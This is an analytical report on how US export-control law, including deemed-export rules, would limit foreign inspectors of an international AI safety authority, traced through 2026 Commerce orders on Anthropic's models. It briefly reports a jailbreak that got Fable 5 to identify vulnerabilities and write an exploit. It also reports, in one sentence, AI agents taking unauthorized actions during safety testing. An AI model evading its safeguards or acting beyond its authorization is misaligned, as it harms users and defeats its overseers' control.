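# Export controls and the foreign-national staff of an international AI safety authority

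## What export controls have to do with safety staff

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and knowledge people may send abroad, and to whom. Most items on the control lists have a military use or could acquire one. An exporter checks whether sending an item to a particular destination requires a license and, if it does, applies for one and waits for a decision. The United States controls exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the main rules, takes foreign policy to include chemical and biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, missiles, regional stability, crime, terrorism and United Nations sanctions.

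Under US export controls, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it to that colleague's country, even when both people are in an office in California. For most employers this is a routine compliance task, but it could prevent an international body from operating if its staff must closely examine an AI model held in the United States.

Two sets of US regulations matter most here. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defense articles and services on the US Munitions List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and many with no military use. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, they extend to every item inside the United States and every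 item of US origin anywhere, apart from exclusions such as published information and items that another agency controls exclusively. An exporter needs a license only when a further provision requires one for the transaction. A pencil in a Chicago shop, for example, is subject to the EAR, but nobody needs a license to mail it to Toronto. An advanced AI model is a commercial product with conceivable military uses, so it falls mainly under the EAR, and the ITAR apply only in marginal cases.

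### When knowledge counts as an export

In the EAR, "item" covers commodities, software and technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. For example, the drawings for a factory machine and the process settings that make it work are technology, while the machine itself is a commodity.

Export controls cover technology as well as goods because a country that cannot buy a machine may learn to build it instead, and customs officers cannot stop a person from carrying that knowledge home. US regulators therefore treat the export as happening when someone shares the knowledge with a foreign national, even if the conversation takes place inside the United States.

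Export controls covered the release of technology to foreign nationals long before anyone applied the idea to AI. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for a session on export rules, reproduces the Commerce Department's wording of the time, which already counted such a release as an export, along with physical shipment. People came to call this a "deemed export", a name that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* still describes as informal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) later rewrote the definitions of export, release, technology and foreign person in a single rule, to make them clearer and closer to the ITAR. Congress has since put the idea into statute, and the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines "export" to include the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A company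 challenging the rule can therefore dispute what counts as a release, but can hardly dispute that a release on American soil can be an export. The State Department has a parallel provision for military technical data, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*.

The current Commerce rule, 15 CFR 734.13, first defines "export" as sending an item out of the country. Its second definition applies inside the United States, when someone reveals technology or source code to a foreign person or hands it over in some other way. Object code is left out of this definition. Source code is a program as its programmers write it, and object code is the version that the machine runs. This second kind of export, called a deemed export, is treated as going to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Release can happen by showing or telling, provided that the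 foreign person actually sees or hears the technology.

Suppose a chip company in San Jose employs a German process engineer on a work visa, and a colleague shows her a controlled fabrication design on a meeting-room screen and explains it. Legally, the company has exported the design to Germany, even though nothing has left the building. If it would have needed a license to mail the drawings to Germany, it needed one to show them to her. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, so there would have been no export if the engineer had held a green card. If she had come from a country for which that design needs no license, showing it to her would still have been an export, but a lawful one.

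Employers first encounter the rule in visa paperwork. Upadhyay (2026) writes in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that an employer petitioning for an H-1B worker must certify either that it needs no license to release controlled technology to that worker or that it will get one before giving access. Upadhyay, a lawyer who advises technology companies, lists "certain AI model training parameters" among the things that may require permission. Civil fines under the EAR can exceed $374,000 per violation, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A lab's lawyers will consider these penalties when a foreign inspector asks to see a file.

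The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The definition also covers companies and groups not organized under US law, foreign governments and, by name, international organizations. An oversight body that several states set up by treaty would thus be a foreign person itself. A lab that gave it a controlled file would appear to be dealing with a foreign person even if the official who received the file were a US citizen. It is hard to tell from § 734.13 which country the file would count as having gone to, since such a body has no citizenship or permanent residency.

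US export controls can still apply if the authority moves its office abroad. When someone outside the United States reveals US-controlled technology to a national of a third country, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat this, with some exceptions, as a deemed reexport to that country. The rule could apply to an inspectorate in The Hague with Dutch, Korean and Canadian staff.

### A safety authority and what it must see

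Several groups have proposed that states build frontier AI (models at or near the state of the art) in a jointly owned lab. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses mid-sized economies that have talent and computing power but too little of either to keep up alone. It proposes concentrating the work in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, to gather a critical mass of researchers. The staff of most members would therefore work on another member's territory and under its law.

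Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.) The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and host half the computing power. The project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Decisions on when to deploy or release a model would need a two-thirds majority, so the other founders would have a real say, and they could hardly use it well without knowing what the model can do.

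Neither text describes an inspectorate in detail. *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint for an AI lab from the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, comes closest. It proposes two independent expert boards, one for "Mission Alignment" and one for "Scaling & Deployment", to check the lab's work against its goals and values. The member countries would keep ultimate control.

From here on, "safety authority" means a body with staff from several states that oversees the models of a jointly run lab. It would test models before deployment, monitor their training, and report to all the members. The host state is the state where the lab or the authority is located and whose law applies there.

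The staff of such an authority would need more than written assurances from the lab. They would have to send the model prompts and read its answers, for instance to find out whether it will help someone make a pathogen. They would also have to inspect its internals, because a model can give good answers under test for bad reasons, and read the training code, in which the developers set what behavior earns a reward. Finally, they would have to attend technical briefings and question the engineers. Companies already give outside researchers some access voluntarily. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that leading labs have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but doubts how much such promises mean without regulation, and suggests that a "CERN for AI" could broker better access. An authority backed by a treaty could demand access, though the lab could comply only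 as far as the host state's law allows.

Inspecting internals means working with the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and the architecture, the plan by which the model combines them, has the whole working model. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them closed, and that May the new administration announced the framework's rescission. Even without their own entry on the control list, weights look much like technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 blog essay about one of Anthropic's models, regards access to the weights as probably a release. An ordinary user's access is different, because someone who types a prompt and gets a reply doesn't see the weights, architecture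 or source code. A deeper inspection is therefore more likely to be an export, but it is also better able to find a hidden fault.

### Chosen by nationality, sorted by nationality

An international safety authority chooses its staff from different states on purpose. A British or Korean inspector in an American data center is useful to her own government because she does not answer to the US government. But under the deemed-export rule, her foreign nationality can be a reason to restrict her access to the technology she is there to inspect.

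Suppose that the models in a data center in the US half of the project in the Forethought proposal need an export license for every destination, and that nobody has obtained one yet. American inspectors could examine the weights there, but inspectors from the other eight founding members could not unless they held green cards. The proposal gives every founding member's leadership access to kill switches, and splits the encrypted weights among them, to guard against the United States taking over the project. With the foreign inspectors shut out, the other founders would still have their switches, but would depend on American inspectors to tell them when to use one. The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal covers equity, votes and the location of computing power, but has no article on export licenses.

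The controls partly address a real security risk. An inspector who learns how a frontier model is built has knowledge that a rival lab would pay for and that her own government may ask her about. Forethought concedes that more participating countries could make information security harder, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests tiers of membership partly to protect sensitive technology. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two rivals back one lab together, and the difficulty is greatest under this plan. The foreign overseers would come from China, the target of many U.S. technology controls, and their participation would be central to the plan's purpose.

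The rule requires permission only for access to what the government controls, and it does not forbid that access outright. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains that most university research involves no deemed exports because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded from the rules. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. That made it hard to keep assuming, as one could for some years, that access to AI models would also fall outside the controls.

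What that order did to foreign overseers is the best evidence so far of how the conflict plays out. Whoever drafts a safety authority in its wake has a series of questions to answer, and the first can make most of the others unnecessary:

1. Is the model controlled at all, whether by an entry on the control list or by a letter to one company?
2. If it is, which of the staff's tasks count as exports?
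3. Whose nationality matters, what happens to people with more than one, and how many inspectors remain once the lab has applied the test?
4. How does the lab get permission for the rest, and how long does that take?
5. Would a different host state be better, given that other countries have controls of their own and that US law follows US technology abroad?
6. How did the inspectors of earlier international bodies obtain exemptions, and what blocked those who did not?
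7. What should the host agreement, the treaty that sets the authority's rights and immunities on the host's territory, provide on the subject, and what can the authority still do if the host state stops honoring it?

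## How foreign overseers lost access to US models in 2026

No international AI safety authority existed in 2026. The nearest equivalents were foreign public bodies that tested American models with the developers' consent. The best known was the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. The European Union was also negotiating access. The US government intervened twice to limit these bodies' access, first with a binding export-control order in June and then with an informal request that became public in September.

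Both episodes involve Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations the first of these models, Mythos Preview, so they could repair their own systems. AISI published its tests of the model that month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

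On June 9 Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Some press reports use "Mythos" for both the April and June models, so a claim about "Mythos" may concern the April model, which had already been in use for two months by the June release.

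Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI, the US government and several private groups among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The EU had only just reached an agreement with Anthropic, which offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

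### The order of June 12

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a named transaction now needs a license. According to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply, until further notice, for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

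That sentence contained no exception for allies, governments or safety testing. A British tester in London, a Commission official in Brussels and a German engineer without a green card at Anthropic's San Francisco offices all needed a license. Anthropic complied the same evening. Lawyers dispute whether the Commerce Department had the authority to do this, and in particular whether using a model over the internet is an export.

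Anthropic complied with the restriction on foreigners by switching both models off worldwide, including for Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By Anthropic's account, the product had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

### The reasons the government gave

Reuters, citing the letter, reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also had a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for needing the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a danger but described no evidence for it. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. A news report from the week after the order, available on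 Rep. Liccardo's website, notes that the government had still given no official public explanation.

The more concrete reason officials gave the press was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged on X that Anthropic's chief executive,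 Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it.

The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The article describes a model that Anthropic launched in April for a select group of companies, so the suspicion probably concerned Mythos Preview. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) added that the US had worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. If so, one of those partners came from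 a US ally that Forethought's proposal for a joint project includes among the founding members.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later checked Amazon's report and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company argued that if flaws of this size justified a recall, no developer could launch a frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

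Outsiders mostly took Anthropic's side. Reuters counted more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts who signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had itself tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it. The comparison with weaker models comes from Anthropic's own tests and served its commercial interest, but it is specific enough for others to repeat. If the comparison holds, the jailbreak was a poor reason to recall Fable 5. The comparison does little to address the fear of diversion, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would have less need of a jailbreak.

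The fullest official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body and the American counterpart of AISI, did the technical assessment. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval, so the Commerce Department could cut off every foreign overseer by itself in one afternoon.

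### What the order did to foreign testers

The loss is clearest for the EU. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, says the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. Chatham House writes that the EU lost its access days after Anthropic had offered it. Neither account shows that European officials had begun any serious testing by then. In the Financial Times report, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because it stopped foreign governments from using the model just when allies were supposed to be using it for cyberdefense.

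The accounts from Anthropic and Chatham House do not establish that access for the British institute, AISI, stopped in June. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions AISI only as a pre-launch tester and does not describe its access afterward. Chatham House writes of restricted access for "non-US AI safety institutes" but names none. If AISI staff were still working on either model on the evening of June 12, Lutnick's wording required a license for them to continue, and the general shutdown would probably have cut them off anyway.

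CAISI, by contrast, kept working. In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. By June 30, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, they found both extraordinarily strong. The controls were still in force when CAISI tested the new safeguards, so its foreign counterparts would have needed a license to do the same.

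### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Commerce first eased the controls after two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Mythos 5 no longer needed a license for certain trusted partners. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 institutions, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under control, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

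This exemption depended on the employer. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again on June 26, but a French official in Paris could not, although both were legally foreign persons. The letter shows that the Commerce Department could clear an institution's entire staff, whatever their nationality, without licensing each person separately, and could have done so for a safety authority. The clearance was also easy to revoke, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

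On June 30 he ended the controls altogether, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a license any longer, even for a deemed export. In the withdrawal letter, he credited Anthropic with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. A set of US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, even though a license was no longer required.

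Lutnick attached conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the US government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a common industry standard. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding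 requests more often.

None of these commitments was to a foreign government or institute. Before June, Anthropic could decide for itself which testers to invite. Afterward, it had promised to work with the US government on how to release future models, under the threat of renewed controls. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch".

### Requests in place of orders

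On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that avoided mandatory controls on AI models. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities and called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show their frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before release. It also specified that its provisions should not be read as creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a basis in statute.

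In practice the government could get much the same result by asking. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied without an order, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about the process. The administration agreed to a broad release in July. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, so labs will not treat a White House request as optional.

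*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the result amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote it, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any check by Congress or the courts.

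The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) relays a report that it covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models, although the White House calls participation voluntary. For the people running an overseas testing body, the most important question is whether the framework forbids developers to share models with foreign governments. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed this question among those that outsiders could not answer.

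### AISI and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, again to a limited group, without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times, as summarized by The Next Web, reported that this was the first time a major model had been released without going to the British institute first, and that comparable US organizations did get it. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and promised to expand access to domestic and international partners in coordination with the US government. It did not explain why AISI was not among the first to get access. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American labs, but the Cabinet Office was conciliatory in public and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

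On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, though the company declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The request is a likely explanation for the decision on Mythos 5.1, but this is unproven because the public record does not show when the White House first made it.

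The request did not rest on any export rule. The government sent no is-informed letter, required no license, and attached no penalty. AISI can test American models only with their developers' consent, so the government only had to persuade two companies to withdraw it.

The legal-technology firm Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order within two weeks and asked a federal judge to vacate it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Nobody could do the same in September, because there was no order to vacate. For the same reason, an exemption from export controls would not have helped AISI. It needed a right, binding on the labs, to receive their models, and a promise from the US government not to obstruct it.

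The EU, by contrast, gained access to a US model that month, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. The model had launched about three months earlier, and Anthropic had already replaced it. Bloomberg reported that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### Should the host state test first?

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the labs are American companies, and the United States wants to be sure its own systems are secure before partners receive the models. The security argument has some force, because a model that finds unknown flaws gives its holder an advantage until someone repairs them, and each additional holder is another place the model or its findings could leak from. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is consistent with AISI's earlier tests, because US agencies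 may have gone first and still left the British enough time to test before launch.

Whether it does any harm for a foreign institute to test after US agencies therefore depends on the time available. The executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a release. If US agencies use most of that period, a foreign institute gets the model after the public does, too late for its findings to change the launch. Making AISI wait also adds little security for a model like Fable 5, which anyone can use from the day of release. It adds more for a Mythos model, which Anthropic does not sell to the public.

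Some of the American objections had little to do with software flaws. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump said "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, expected such objections to continue. In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and can see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". An authority with its own treaty would arouse this suspicion even more, unless the United States were a member and had agreed to the inspections.

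The critics' main point was about competence. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the rule gave the weaker team the first look, and sometimes the only one before launch. AISI's recent work partly supports his claim, since in August its testers had caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in the lab. Chatham House had argued more broadly in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence countries would have to rely on in a shared crisis.

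Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary arrangement. He wrote that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal requirement would have strengthened AISI's position in September, when the companies faced only a request, but it would help less against an order like that of June 12. If British law required a company to hand over a model and American law forbade exporting it, the company could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain.

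### Since October

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British government early access to their models for safety testing without coming into conflict with the administration. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, links the change to a softer stance in Washington, where a new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents with their models. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

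Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since at least September 1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still has no legal power to compel a company to share anything, and they conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. They advise it to develop work that does not depend on the labs' goodwill, such as research on verification and support for private testing firms. The reversal allows the labs to share their models but does not require them to.

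By late November Anthropic had released another version. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the model to vetted organizations that apply through verification programs. The page lists no government testers, so it does not show whether AISI received the model before the launch. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

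## Is the model controlled? Lists, letters and exclusions

As of December 2026, the US control list has no entry for AI models or their weights. An American lab can probably show a closed frontier model's weights to a British or Japanese inspector without a license if the Commerce Department has not written to that lab and nothing in the material falls under an older entry, such as those on encryption. This can change within hours, as it did for Anthropic on June 12.

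A lab first checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Published material, for example, is not. If the item is subject to the EAR, the lab looks for a matching entry on the control list, identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that matches no entry is called EAR99 and needs a license only for embargoed countries, blacklisted parties and forbidden uses. Finally, the lab checks whether the government has told it that a particular transaction needs a license anyway.

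The government can impose a license requirement in five ways:

| Route | Who decides | How fast | What notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the control list | BIS, normally after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments | Months of drafting, then effective on publication if BIS wishes | Federal Register; comments often come afterward |
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | BIS, with the agreement of Defense and State | Effective on publication; lapses after a year unless BIS extends it | Federal Register |
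| Interim control on emerging technology | Commerce, for technology that several agencies have identified together | Slow to identify, quick to control | Public comment on the identification; the control itself can go to one company |
| Is-informed letter | BIS alone | The same day | None to the public |
| Military list under the ITAR | State Department | Months as a rule, faster for a single item | Federal Register for a new entry; a ruling on one product goes to its maker |

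### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

An ECCN starts with a digit for the field and a letter for the kind of item, such as D for software and E for technology. BIS classified model weights as computer technology when it added ECCN 4E091 in its January 2025 framework. It reasoned that a hostile state could copy a model's architecture or supporting code but do little with them without the weights, and could not train its own model without thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily and share copies in moments.

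The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, or individual calculations. BIS used this count as a rough measure of ability and conceded that better measures might emerge. Developers decide how many operations to use before training begins, so a lab would have known in advance whether its next model needed a license. The threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the day had used, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

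BIS required a license to export model weights to any destination in the world, with an exclusion for some employees. It would normally refuse a license for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 favored partner countries. Entities from the partner countries could receive weights under a license exception if they met security conditions. All nine founding members in Forethought's proposal for a joint project were on the favored list, so the control would have caused that project fairly little trouble. A project that included India or Brazil would have had to overcome a presumption of denial.

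The entry did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was exempt even though it exceeded the original threshold. Every strong open release would therefore have raised the threshold. The entry also exempted a closed model that a company made by training a published model further, as long as the company added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training, whichever was higher.

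The framework took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had to start complying on May 15, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On May 13, the new administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the text stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 for a ruling on whether the press release announcing the rescission was itself a rule.

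BIS sent a rule rescinding the framework to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective November 19, formally ended the framework and confirms that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the rule removes. For the 18 months before the rule took effect, a lab that sent weights abroad depended on an instruction to enforcement staff that a later official could have withdrawn.

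BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no replacement for the control on weights. The rule mainly concerns chips and foreign data centers, and it keeps some of the framework's chip provisions, including worldwide US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made computing items. A search of the rule for "AI" will find little, because BIS now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", under an executive order that changed the official term. If a host agreement defines its subject only as "artificial intelligence", there may be a dispute over whether it covers what BIS calls "Super Intelligence".

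BIS could add a new entry for weights with little warning, because Congress exempted export-control rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday, it took effect that Thursday, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Ten days before the November rule, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) used the same exemption to prolong the suspension of an unrelated rule, effective on the day of publication.

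### Older entries that can catch part of a lab's work

Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, weights and training code will usually be EAR99. But some of a frontier lab's other work matches entries that predate the AI boom.

The encryption controls are the most likely to apply. ECCN 5D002 covers software that uses cryptography to secure information, and ECCN 5E002 covers the related technology. Both require a license for every country except Canada, unless an exception applies. ECCN 5E002 also covers technical data from procedures that test how the listed security features are implemented. An inspector who checks how well a lab protects its weights could receive or produce such data. Under Forethought's plan, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights. Briefing foreign members on a custom encryption system might need a license even if the model did not. Systems that use standard commercial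 encryption would cause fewer problems, since BIS treats mass-market products more leniently.

Other entries concern hacking tools. ECCN 5A004 covers equipment designed to break encryption and recover keys or plain text, and ECCN 5D002 covers the matching software. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning code that gets past a computer's protections to extract data or alter how the machine runs. A general-purpose model that can write an exploit on request is hard to describe as specially designed to do so. A program that directs the model to find flaws, write exploits and deliver them to a target fits the description better. Testers build such programs to measure how dangerous a model is, so a safety authority could find that its test software is more clearly controlled than the model.

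Labs that design their own chips also hold controlled technology. ECCN 3E001 covers the information needed to develop or produce the advanced processors that US rules restrict. An inspector examining how a model was trained rarely needs the chip designs, and the lab can keep them in a separate system. If the designs are in the same files as the training records, their license requirement will delay access to the records too.

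### Temporary entries and emerging technology

BIS can control a new item before it has written a permanent entry for it by using a temporary category called 0Y521, where Y stands for the letter that shows the type of item. In January 2020, for example, it used ECCN 0D521 to control software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images automatically. The rule took effect on the day BIS published it and required a license for every country except Canada.

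Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has settled on technical parameters. A temporary entry would be better for foreign inspectors than a letter, because every lab could read it and the authority's lawyers could prepare. BIS would also need the Defense and State departments to agree, and State would at least have a reason to raise allies' interests.

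Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), also lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several agencies first identify the technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce then sets controls on them, which can be interim, such as telling one company that it needs a license.

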